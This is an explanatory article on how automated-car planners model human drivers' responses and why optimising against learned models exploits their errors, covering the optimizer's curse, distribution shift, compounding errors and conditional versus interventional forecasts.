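# How planners exploit errors in their own learned models of human response

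## How does a car plan around the way it expects people to respond?

When an automated car merges into a dense lane, whether a gap is long enough depends on what the driver behind the gap does once the car starts to move over, so the car cannot find a good path from the road layout alone. The car's planner, the software that chooses its movements, searches possible sequences of steering and acceleration for the one with the best predicted outcome. To predict these outcomes, it needs a human model, which is a rule, learned from data or assumed, for what a person will do. Over the past decade, roboticists have built influence-aware planners, which also count the robot's own effect on people when they score a plan. These planners can get a car through merges that older planners do not attempt, but they make the quality of the plan depend on a guess about someone else's behaviour.

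The older approach treats other drivers as moving obstacles. The planner forecasts where each car will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a path that avoids them all. The forecasts do not depend on what the planner's own car does. If the planner forecasts that every driver in the lane will hold position, there may be no acceptable path, and the car waits. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem, and Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, still list it as the weakness of planners that predict first and then plan.

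A human driver trying to merge edges towards the lane line and watches whether the car behind gives way. A planner can find that manoeuvre too, if its human model includes drivers' tendency to brake when someone moves in ahead of them. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares a planner that treats the person as an obstacle with one that accounts for its influence on them. The first merges behind the person, while the second merges ahead because it predicts that they will brake and open a gap.

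### States, rewards and replanning

The planner works with a state, x, which describes the situation at one moment. In the driving simulator of Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, each car contributes four numbers to it: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. An action is a steering input plus an acceleration. Writing R for the robot and H for the human, the next state follows from the present one and from what both of them do:

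x(t+1) = f( x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t) )

The planner also has a reward, a number for each step that is higher when things go better for the car. It is a weighted sum of features such as distance to the target lane, distance to other cars and position on the road. The total over the next N steps is R_R(x, u_R, u_H), where u_R and u_H now stand for whole sequences of actions. The reward depends on the person's actions as well as the car's, so a merge scores well if the other driver slows down and very badly otherwise.

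Planning a whole trip this way would take far too much computation, so the planner looks only a short stretch ahead. It finds the best sequence for the next N steps, carries out the first action, observes where everyone has ended up, and solves the problem again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning makes up for a good deal of error in the human model. In an online experiment that Dragan reports, 234 people solved route puzzles with a simulated robot whose human model was plainly too simple, since it treated the person as a perfect collaborator following the jointly optimal plan. A robot that recomputed its plan after each human move still finished significantly faster than one that stuck to its first plan. But a car already halfway across a lane line has fewer ways to recover from a wrong guess than the puzzle robot, which could always recover by taking more time.

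### A driver as a noisy optimiser

One common human model gives the driver a reward function too, R_H, and supposes that the driver mostly does what scores well on it. In the noisily rational model, a sequence of actions becomes exponentially more likely as its reward for the person rises:

P(u_H | x, u_R) ∝ exp( β · R_H(x, u_R, u_H) )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the total over all possible sequences turns the scores into probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take a driver who can either brake, with reward 1, or hold speed, with reward 0. At β = 0 the model gives each option a 50% chance. At β = 1 braking gets 73%, at β = 3 it gets 95%, and as β grows without limit the driver brakes for certain. *Human irrationality* (2021) accordingly calls β the rationality constant. (Some later planners re-estimate it on the move, as a gauge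 of how far to trust the model.)

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise of this kind cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice. In driving, for example, someone who has not seen the merging car is not making a slightly noisy version of the choice that someone who has seen it would make.

The usual way to get the driver's reward is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward that would make that behaviour most probable under the formula above. Sadigh wrote the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and a bell-shaped term around the other car for avoiding collisions. Her version has no separate β, since doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling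 β. She chose the weights to fit demonstrations by a single driver in a simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes.

### Planning through the other driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) combine these pieces in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. In principle, the car and the driver are playing a game where each one's best action depends on the other's. Sadigh and colleagues argue against solving it as a game because the computation is prohibitive, there may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and people do not solve games when they drive.

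The 2016 formulation replaces the game with two nested searches. It takes a candidate plan u_R for the car and computes the person's best response to it, meaning the actions that would earn the person the most if the car's plan were fixed:

û_H(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

It then puts that response into the car's own reward, in the place where the person's actions go, and searches for the best plan:

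u_R = the plan that maximises R_R( x, u_R, û_H(x, u_R) )

Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, with the car as leader. It assumes the person can see a plan that exists only in the car's computer. Sadigh defends this assumption by arguing that people can extrapolate what a car will do over a short horizon, but the assumption is itself a source of error.

How the search improves a plan is worth following, because it isolates what is new. The planner starts from a candidate and computes how the car's reward would change if the plan changed slightly:

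dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂û_H/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect, such as getting closer to the target lane. The second is the indirect effect through the other driver, which is how much the driver's actions shift when the plan shifts, multiplied by how much that shift is worth to the car. This second term is zero for a planner that treats people as obstacles, because ∂û_H/∂u_R is zero, but it can be the whole reason an influence-aware planner chooses a manoeuvre.

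To get that quantity, Sadigh uses the fact that at the person's best response no small change of action can raise the person's reward, so the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero there. Differentiating this condition gives

∂û_H/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The planner uses the second derivatives of a reward function, fitted in this case to one person's driving, to estimate how much a small change in the car's actions will change another driver's actions. The driver model includes noise while the reward weights are being learned, but the planner assumes the person will always take the best action under the fitted function. Sadigh names planning with a probabilistic model as a next step.

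### What the first experiments found

The tests compared a car that had only an ordinary driving reward with one whose reward also included a term for some effect on the person. When the extra term penalised the square of the human car's speed, the planner steered in front of the person to make them brake. When it rewarded the person's sideways position, the car occupied two lanes and left the third open for the person to pass. At an intersection, where the aim was for the person to go first, the car backed up slightly. The planner's search produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

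Ten people, each licensed to drive for at least two years, then drove the human car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sadigh reports that they drove significantly slower when the planner's goal was to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) and moved sideways in the intended direction (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). Significantly more of them crossed the intersection first when the planner's goal was to make them do so (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

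These effects are large, but they come from a small group of drivers. They show that the car could deliberately change how people drove. The experiment didn't measure how much this kind of planning helps in an ordinary merge, because the conditions differed in the car's reward. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the influence-aware planner is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

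Sadigh plotted the real drivers' speeds alongside those of a simulated driver who obeys the human model exactly, which is the best case for the car. The real drivers' speeds changed in the same direction as the simulated driver's but did not match them. In a simulator, this mismatch mattered little. Sadigh acknowledges in the thesis that the work covers one human driver at a time, that it would need more emphasis on safety before going on a road, and that some drivers are too aggressive to brake when the car merges in front of them. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) shows a variant in which the car abandons the merge if the other driver seems distracted.

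### From reward functions to neural networks

Planners now use more kinds of human models. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie et al., 2025) traces a move from models based on physics or planning to neural networks. A reward-based model like Sadigh's is based on planning. It is small enough to read and can compute a response to a situation nobody recorded, but it accounts for only a handful of features. A neural network learns patterns of movement from large recordings of traffic, without anyone specifying what drivers want, and usually predicts several possible futures with a probability for each.

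In the basic form that Wang and colleagues describe, the network takes the recent past as input and returns a forecast. A planner that simply steers around this forecast again treats people as obstacles, however accurate the forecast is. The forecast can reflect the car's influence on people only if the network also takes the car's candidate plan as input.

Mustafa and colleagues built a planner that accounts for how surrounding cars might respond to its actions. It creates a batch of candidate plans by adding random variations to its current plan. For representative candidates, a network called SMART generates several possible futures for the surrounding cars, one step at a time, much as a language model generates text. Each step depends on what the planning car has done up to that point. The planner estimates the chance of a collision across those futures and adds it to the candidate's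 total penalty. It then averages all the candidates into a new plan, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties. The car carries out the first action of that plan, and the process starts over.

In simulated merges into an adjacent lane, with other cars that ranged from cooperative to uncooperative, this planner completed 75% of its merges. A planner with the same network that forecast first and planned second completed 37.5%. (The study gives 20 runs per planner, though its merge percentages would fit 16 better.)

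Other systems mix the two kinds of model. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes five possible futures for each surrounding car from a network that ignores the planning car's intentions. It then re-weights these futures and that car's candidate paths in turn, ten times, using a hand-written reward for distance, progress and comfort. On 30 difficult lane-change scenarios with learned, reactive traffic, it scored 70.0 out of 100, against 63.4 for a planner that chose from the same kind of candidate paths but assumed that everyone else would keep a constant velocity. On a large set of mostly routine scenarios, it scored slightly lower than the constant-velocity planner, 87.4 against 88.5. Modelling influence therefore seems to help mainly when a car has to get another to make room.

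A wrong guess is also dangerous in those places. Mustafa and colleagues ran a second test, an on-ramp merge in which the approaching car sometimes did not yield. Their full system had no collisions in 20 runs. Three variants that also fed the car's plan into the forecasts, but made less use of the uncertainty in them, each collided in three to five of 20 runs, and the planner that forecast before planning collided in two. These counts are too small to rank the planners with any confidence. Mustafa and colleagues' explanation is more informative: overly optimistic forecasts led the planner to underestimate the risk of a collision. The car merged because its model wrongly predicted that the other driver would yield.

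## Why does searching for the best plan lead to the human model's errors?

A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the human model is wrong about it, and the planner can't tell which from the score alone. The search therefore favors plans whose scores the model overestimates, so even occasional errors can do more harm than they would if they affected plans at random. Roboticists call it model exploitation when a plan wins because of an error. Model optimism is the return the planner predicts for its chosen plan minus the return it then receives.

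Searching for the best plan leads to the model's errors for two reasons. The plan with the best predicted outcome tends to be one the model is too optimistic about, even if the model's errors average out to zero. Optimised plans also create situations that differ from those in the training data, and this distribution shift makes the errors larger to begin with.

### The best of many guesses

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a problem with selection in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated.

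The same thing happens with merges. Suppose a car could merge in several ways, earlier or later, more sharply or more gently. All are actually equally good, and each would make the driver behind brake at 1 m/s². The human model predicts the braking for each merge with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m/s².

The prediction for any single merge is right on average. But the largest of ten independent normal draws is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to figures from Smith and Winkler reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The planner therefore predicts an average of 1 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 1.77 m/s² for the merge it picks. With 100 draws, the largest is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 2.25 m/s².

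A driver who brakes at a constant rate *a* for two seconds falls back by 2*a* metres, compared with holding speed. That turns the predictions into road space:

| Merges compared | Predicted braking for the chosen merge | Space the car expects after 2 s | Space it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m/s² | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 | 1.42 m/s² | 2.8 m | 2.0 m |
| 10 | 1.77 m/s² | 3.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 100 | 2.25 m/s² | 4.5 m | 2.0 m |
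| 1,000 | 2.62 m/s² | 5.2 m | 2.0 m |

With 100 candidates, the car is 2.5 m short, more than half the length of a typical car. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less to the shortfall than the one before. But searching more doesn't find a better merge in this example, because all the merges are equally good.

The effect doesn't depend on the errors being normal, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes makes clear. Write c for the plan with the highest estimate and b for the plan that is truly best, with v for true values and ṽ for estimates. Then

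ṽ_c − v_c ≥ ṽ_c − v_b ≥ ṽ_b − v_b

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one because no plan has a higher estimate than c. So the overestimate for c, the chosen plan, is at least as large as the overestimate for b, the truly best plan. The overestimate for b averages zero because which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. The overestimate for c must therefore average zero or more.

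Real errors are rarely independent. Two merges that begin a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same merge, so a model that overestimates the driver's response to one will probably overestimate the response to the other. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the planner predicts 1.54 m/s² for the best of ten merges instead of 1.77, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts 1.24.

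The error shared by all the merge predictions can still mislead the planner. It raises or lowers those predictions together, so it affects whether the car merges at all but not which merge ranks highest, because staying in lane requires nothing from the driver behind. A planner that merges only when the predicted gap is long enough will merge more often when the shared error makes that gap look longer, so it selects for favourable errors across occasions instead of across plans.

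Real differences between the plans also weaken the curse, because the plan that scores highest is then often the one that is actually best. If three merges would make the driver brake at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s², with the same independent errors as before, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time. Its average overestimate is 0.27 m/s², against 0.42 for three equal merges. If the merges would produce 0, 1 and 2 m/s², it picks correctly 92% of the time and the overestimate falls to about 0.1. These numbers are rescaled from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original article, which had reported faulty simulation results. The faulty results made the curse seem to fade much faster, giving a disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.54 at the narrower spacing. The curse is worst when the candidates are nearly equal, which is often the case late in a search, after the planner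 has discarded the plainly bad merges.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what seemed likely beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates, and then ranking the options by the adjusted values. Done correctly, this removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim questions where the necessary probabilities would come from. Engineers can measure a human model's typical error on recorded traffic, but that error only shows how noisy the model is on plans like the recorded ones, and an optimised plan may be nothing like them.

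### Plans that leave the data behind

Neural networks tend to make large errors on inputs unlike their training examples. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) explain that an effective optimiser can converge on such inputs because the network wrongly predicts very high rewards for some of them.

Larger errors also strengthen selection. Suppose that five of ten merges resemble those in the training data, with a typical error of 0.5 m/s² as before, and the other five are unfamiliar, with a typical error of 1.5 m/s². All ten would still make the driver brake at 1 m/s². The highest prediction averages 1.58 m/s² among the familiar merges and 2.74 m/s² among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar merge, with a predicted space of about 5.5 m and an actual space of 2 m. The search favours plans unlike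 those in the training data, even though the reward includes no term for novelty.

Errors outside the training data also needn't average zero. A model trained on polite merges may have learned that drivers brake harder the closer the other car cuts in. If it extends this pattern to closer cut-ins than it was trained on, it will predict very hard braking even where some real drivers would hold their speed or accelerate to close the gap.

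An industrial example shows the whole sequence. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, run by conventional controllers that pursued randomly chosen targets. They then had an optimiser use the network to plan how to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol an hour, a task that conventional controllers had managed. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they applied it to the reactor without corrections along the way, the measurements differed greatly from the network's predictions, and the pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit.

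The severity of the problem depended on the task and the optimiser. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole and the planner controls a single force, predicted and obtained rewards agreed after five episodes of training. In Half-cheetah, a simulated running animal with several joints to control, they diverged. The stronger optimiser, which followed the model's gradients, exploited the model more than one that sampled action sequences at random and refined the best. Boney and colleagues compare this kind of planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone adjusts a network's input until it gives a desired output.

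They also tested whether unfamiliarity was the cause by subtracting a penalty from the score of any plan that looked unlike past experience. In Half-cheetah, with models trained for 300 episodes, the gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty, driving the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, its average return was 12,796. The sampling planner's return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, but results varied so much between runs that this smaller gain is uncertain. The gradient-based planner's improvement strongly suggests that unfamiliar plans caused much of the problem.

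An influence-aware car is likely to face this shift because it is designed to create situations that would not otherwise arise. Sadigh, for example, fitted her driver model to driving among cars on fixed routes, but her planner used it to predict responses to a car that chose its actions to change what people did.

### Errors that grow along the plan

To look several steps ahead, the planner feeds the model's output back in as input. The model predicts the next state, then predicts the one after that from its own prediction. Let ε be the largest error it makes in a single step, and L the factor by which each step stretches an error already present. After N steps the error can reach

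ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1))

With L = 1, errors simply add up, so the total after 20 steps is at most 20ε. That limit rises to about 57ε with L = 1.1 and about 187ε with L = 1.2.

Small errors grow through motion alone. If a model overestimates a driver's braking by a steady 0.1 m/s², it misplaces the driver's car by 5 cm after one second and by 1.25 m after five. Interaction can make this worse. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver has started to fall back, its next prediction starts from a gap that doesn't exist, with the merging car already partly in the lane. Most drivers would keep braking in that situation, so a prediction of further braking looks reasonable.

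Compounding errors also move predictions away from the training data. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out that physical constraints confine a real system to a small part of the states that a network could output. Long predictions inevitably drift outside that part. The model's behaviour there is close to random, and planners very often find high rewards in those states.

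Selection can also happen repeatedly within a plan. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Smith and Winkler's article, considers decisions made in several stages. The same bias arises when a decision-maker alternates between averaging over what might happen and picking the best option.

Replanning gives errors less time to accumulate, as Boney, Kannala and Ilin note, but each new search usually starts from the previous plan and improves it further. In Half-cheetah, they found that this made exploitation worse, because the planner in effect spent more rounds optimising against the same model.

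### Why a low average error is not enough

Engineers usually judge a predictive model by its average error on recordings held back from training. That average is a poor guide to the model's error on the one plan a search will choose. For example, a model might predict braking to within 0.1 m/s² for 999 merges in every 1,000 and overestimate it by 3 m/s² for the other one. Its average error would be hardly more than 0.1 m/s². The chance that a planner's options include a bad merge is 1% if it compares ten merges drawn at random and 63% if it compares 1,000, and the planner will almost certainly choose a bad merge if there is one. A search that follows the model's gradients towards higher scores may find one with far fewer comparisons.

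Lutter and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated game where the planner must swing a ball on a string into a cup. For ordinary sequences of actions, the learned model correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup. The error appeared only during planning, when the search found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass straight through the cup.

They also found that models with lower average error could lead to worse planning. Training models to predict more steps ahead kept reducing the error on held-out data, but planning worked best with models trained on three to five steps and got worse on two of the tasks when the training horizon was very long. In the ball-and-cup game, only a coarse time step gave a high reward, even though its average error was about ten times that of finer ones. For that task, the model has to predict that the ball can't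 go through the cup, but not exactly where the ball goes after a bounce.

Similarly, a model might predict every car's position to within a few centimetres in ordinary traffic but be wrong about whether a particular driver will let a merging car in. Its average error could still be low, because most of the recorded seconds used to calculate it contain no such decision.

### Measured optimism

Lutter and colleagues measured model optimism in five simulated tasks, from Cartpole to a humanoid figure. They trained the models on 500 episodes per task, including random and expert movements, and ran the same planner with the learned model and with the true simulator. The planner frequently overestimated its future reward with the learned models but rarely did with the true simulator. The search alone was therefore not enough to cause this optimism.

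For the four simpler tasks, the most common difference between predicted and obtained reward was about zero. For the humanoid, the predicted reward was too high at nearly every time step, and the planner found action sequences that, in the model, let the figure float in mid-air. Averaging over several separately trained networks improved the results but did not prevent exploitation. The problem also occurs on physical robots. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review based largely on their own work with such robots, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report that planners using learned video predictions to move objects exploited inaccuracies in the model and the reward, which made their performance inconsistent.

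*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared four planners that steered a simulated robot to a series of goals past hazards, using models trained only on logged data. Two planners sampled large numbers of action sequences, and two refined a plan using the model's gradients. When planning ten steps ahead, all four were optimistic by about the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19, which is large given that reaching a goal earned a bonus of 1.

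Younger attributes the gap to the value function, the part of the model that estimates the reward after the plan ends. Training had fitted this function to the better outcomes in the data instead of the average ones, so it was optimistic before any search began. The planners searched in different ways, so their gaps should have differed if exploitation had been the main cause. The gap was larger at 30 steps, from 2.41 to 2.56, but each horizon had its own trained model, so the longer horizon may not be the reason.

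More search was not consistently harmful either. Younger gave the sampling planners 128 times as many action sequences, 65,536 instead of 512. If the model's errors were independent and normally distributed, that increase would raise the expected overestimate from about 3.0 to about 4.3 standard deviations. On the easier of the two tasks, one planner's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15. The other's fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its share of episodes ending in a safety violation rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both planners' returns rose, with little change in violations. The robot had only two controls, so 512 sequences may already have covered most of what there was to find.

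Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the one task where they compared the two, swinging up a two-part pendulum with a single motor. They credit the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Their planner also searches little. It takes five candidate plans from a policy (a network already trained to choose good actions) and improves each with one gradient step. This requires 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for some older planners. In other tests, longer horizons and more rounds of optimisation sometimes made performance worse. They suggest the model may have been inaccurate that far ahead.

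Spieler and Behnke's planner follows gradients, as did the one that failed completely in Half-cheetah, so the type of optimiser can't be the deciding factor. How far the search moves from familiar behaviour seems more important. Spieler and Behnke suggest that staying close to the policy's actions makes their planner less likely to query the model about situations it hasn't learned. On this evidence, exploitation is severe when a planner has many controls to vary, searches hard, looks far ahead and has sparse data for the plans it reaches. It is also worse near abrupt changes. Lutter and colleagues found that tasks with contact between two moving bodies were especially prone to it, because a tiny change in action determines whether the bodies collide.

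### Why drivers are harder to predict than reactors

None of these measurements involved a person, so applying them to merging is an inference. In some respects a merge looks like one of the easier cases, because the car has only two controls and the planner looks only a few seconds ahead. But a merge can involve an abrupt change, much like a contact, since a slightly smaller gap may determine whether the other driver yields.

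The human model also has less information to work with. In Lutter and colleagues' tasks, the model received essentially the full state of the system, and the same action in the same state led to the same result. Two drivers with identical positions and speeds can respond differently because one is late for work or hasn't seen the merging car, and the planner's state usually contains neither fact. Candidate plans share the resulting error. If the driver behind is looking at a phone, the model is too optimistic about every merge in front of that driver, so comparing more merges won't expose the mistake.

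People also differ from one another and change over time. Unlike a reactor's chemistry, their behavior can depend on who built the controller. Drivers may learn that a certain make of automated car always backs off, and change how they drive around it. A planner in a simulator can try a bad plan, fail and add the result to its training data, but a car can't make reckless merges in traffic to learn how drivers respond.

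Drivers try not to crash, whereas nothing in the simulated reactor acted to keep the pressure under its limit. A driver who did not intend to yield may still brake hard when a car moves across. Such braking probably prevents many collisions that the planner's mistake would otherwise have caused. It also hides the mistake if the log records only that the other car slowed down, because an emergency stop then looks like the yield the model predicted.

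## Why can a forecast based on the car's own plan promise a yield that will not come?

A model of human drivers can be biased in the car's favour even before the planner starts searching. Suppose a network has learned from millions of recorded merges and forecasts similar merges almost perfectly. In those recordings, drivers who moved over had usually waited until the car behind began to fall back. The network therefore learns that when a car moves over, the car behind yields, which is true of the recordings. But when the planner uses the network to evaluate moving its own car over, the network still forecasts a yield, even if the planner's car won't wait for the car behind to fall back.

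The theory of causation distinguishes observing an event from making it happen. A conditional prediction treats the car's future path as an observation, and so as evidence of what everyone nearby was doing. An interventional prediction treats the path as imposed on the car whatever the others do, so other drivers learn about it only as it unfolds. A planner chooses what its car will do, so it needs an interventional prediction.

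*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) addresses the planner's question, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", by training a network to forecast one car's path given the recorded future path of another. On more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, including the other car's path cut the average error from 3.49 m to 3.14 m, or about 10%. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites that gain and builds a planner around a similar network. The planner generates 10 to 30 candidate paths, feeds each one to the network and scores the path together with the forecast. It uses each forecast to predict how others would respond if the car took that path, but the network learned only which paths occurred together in recorded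 driving.

### When the yield comes first

Consider a merge with two steps. First, the driver behind either yields or holds speed, and half of drivers yield. Then the merging driver, having seen this, goes in 95% of cases after a yield and in 5% of cases otherwise. A thousand recorded encounters would look like this:

| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver behind yields | 475 | 25 |
| Driver behind holds speed | 25 | 475 |

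The car went 500 times, and the driver behind had yielded in 475 of those cases, so the conditional forecast of a yield, given that the car goes, is 95%. If a planner sends its car in on all 1,000 occasions, only 500 drivers yield, because each driver has already chosen by the time the car moves. The interventional forecast is therefore 50%. A planner that uses the conditional forecast puts the chance that the driver holds speed at 5% when it is 50%.

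More recordings would not correct the 95%, because it accurately describes the recorded traffic. The error grows as the recorded drivers get more careful. If they had gone in 99% of cases after the driver behind yielded and in 1% of cases otherwise, the conditional forecast would be 99%. If they had ignored the driver behind and gone at random, it would be 50%, the same as the interventional forecast. Unlike the optimiser's curse, this error occurs even when the planner considers only one plan.

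Real drivers also respond after the car starts to move. Suppose two in five of the drivers who at first held speed would brake on seeing the car move over. If the planner always moves its car over, 700 drivers in 1,000 yield, or 70%. In the recordings, 485 of the 500 cars that moved over got a yield, or 97%. Moving over actually raises the chance of a yield by 20 percentage points, but the conditional forecast implies an increase of 47 points.

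### Two cars and a crossing point

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows the effect in a simulation of two cars whose paths cross. Both start 15 m from the crossing point, the human car at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The human car follows a standard formula for how drivers speed up and slow down, with random variation added. The car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has right of way, and the human car slows for the robot car when it doesn't have right of way. At the start the human car has right of way, because it would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot car in 3. The robot car accelerates anyway, at 5 m/s², until it reaches 10 m/s.

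The human driver has little time to respond. If the human car held a steady 8 m/s, the robot would gain right of way only after 0.75 seconds. The human car would then be 9 m from the crossing point and would need to brake at about 3.6 m/s² to stop before it. If it didn't brake, the two cars would reach the point about an eighth of a second apart.

Tang and colleagues compared two distributions for the human car's position over the next two seconds, using 10,000 trials. In the conditional distribution, the human car always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot actually carries out the plan, the human car sometimes doesn't yield, and when it does, it starts slowing much later than the conditional distribution suggests. (A drawing at the start of their paper shows a similar case at a roundabout, with a 100% chance of a yield in the conditional forecast and 70% in reality. Those figures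 are an illustration, not a measurement.)

Likelihood weighting, their method of estimating the conditional distribution, shows where the false yields come from. It runs the simulation many times with the robot's path fixed, then weights each run by how likely an ordinary driver would have been to take that path, given what the human car did in that run. An ordinary driver seldom accelerates hard towards a crossing that a faster car is about to reach, but might do so if the faster car were slowing down. Runs in which the human car happened to slow early therefore count for much more. Weighting every run equally would give the interventional distribution instead.

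In symbols, let h(t) and r(t) be the states of the human and robot cars at step t. The probability of a path for the human car is

interventional: the product over t of p( h(t) | h(t−1), r(t−1) )

conditional: proportional to the product over t of p( h(t) | h(t−1), r(t−1) ) · p( r(t) | h(t−1), r(t−1) )

The weight, the extra factor in the conditional version, describes how a human driver in the robot's place would have responded to the other car. That response is irrelevant once the robot has committed to a path. Tang and colleagues show the same difference with two Bayesian networks, diagrams with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. The conditional network has arrows from the human car's state to the robot's next state and from the robot's state to the human car's next state. Deleting every arrow into the robot's future states gives the interventional network.

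### Catching a network that looks ahead

Nobody can safely repeat this experiment with real drivers, so Tang and colleagues looked for a test that needs only recordings. They used the fact that an effect can't come before its cause. If a planner imposes a path on the car, what the car does in its fifth second can't change what another driver does in the first. A network whose early forecasts depend on the later part of the plan is therefore predicting as if other drivers knew that part in advance.

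They tested Trajectron++, a forecasting network that can take the car's future path as an input, on the nuScenes dataset of recorded driving. They split the car's six-second path into three equal segments and measured how much each one improved the forecast for other road users over the first two seconds. Their measure was the Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding a segment, taken over all combinations of the other segments. When they left a segment out, they filled the gap with samples from a network that had no access to the car's future.

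| Average reduction in position error | From seconds 0–2 of the path | From seconds 2–4 | From seconds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.48 cm | 0.49 cm | 0.44 cm |
| Network with the leak closed | 0.53 cm | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |

In the original network, nearly two-fifths of the total improvement came from parts of the path later than the moment being forecast. One input summarised all six seconds of the path and affected every step of the forecast. Blocking that input removed the later segments' contribution. The network still received the path one step at a time, so it could still forecast reactions.

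These averages are tiny, and the values behind them vary widely between scenes. In the original network, the standard deviation for each segment is more than five times the mean. Most recorded traffic involves little interaction, so the average is a poor guide to a contested merge. The test shows that the network had learned the wrong kind of forecast, but it does not measure how often a planner using it would misjudge another driver. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this precisely would require driving with the model.

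### Why accuracy scores favour the wrong model

A common way to score a forecast is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. In the two-step merge, where the driver behind chooses before the car moves, the scores are:

| Forecast of a yield | Average penalty on recorded merges | Average penalty if the car always goes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (conditional) | 0.20 | 1.52 |
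| 50% (interventional) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The conditional forecast does much better than the alternative on the recordings, where each car chose its path after watching the others, but much worse once a planner acts on it. Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this in Trajectron++. Knowing the car's path improved the model's likelihood score by 13.4% with the leak and by only 4.8% without it, so an engineer who chose by likelihood would have picked the leaking network. The distance between the recorded path and the closest of six forecasts hardly changed when they removed the leak.

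In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison at the self-driving company Waymo. Their network forecasts traffic as a sequence of small movements, two per second, and each road user's next movement depends on everyone's earlier ones. They tested it without another road user's path, with only the part of that path before each step, and with the whole future path from the start. Compared with giving the network no path, giving it the earlier part at each step raised the main accuracy score by 3.7%, and giving it the whole path raised the score by 8.2%.

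More than half of the larger gain therefore depended on information that the other road user could not have had. Seff and colleagues attribute the better scores largely to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. Their example is an automated car waiting behind another car. In recordings, when the car behind moves forward, the car in front has nearly always moved first. If the plan is to drive forward, a forecast that uses the whole path will predict that the car in front will move, so the plan will appear safe. If the automated car carried it out, it would hit the car in front.

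The 10% gain that Tolstaya and colleagues reported also came from a network that took in the whole path at once, so some of that gain may be of this kind. The team chose this design because step-by-step forecasts can compound their errors and rely on random sampling, which the team considered risky in a safety-critical system.

### What newer planners and simulators do

Several recent planners forecast step by step despite those drawbacks, including Mustafa and colleagues' planner, which also probes drivers' intentions. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forecasting network, SMART. After each half-second step, the planner replaces SMART's predicted movement for its own car with the planned one, and SMART then forecasts everyone's next movement.

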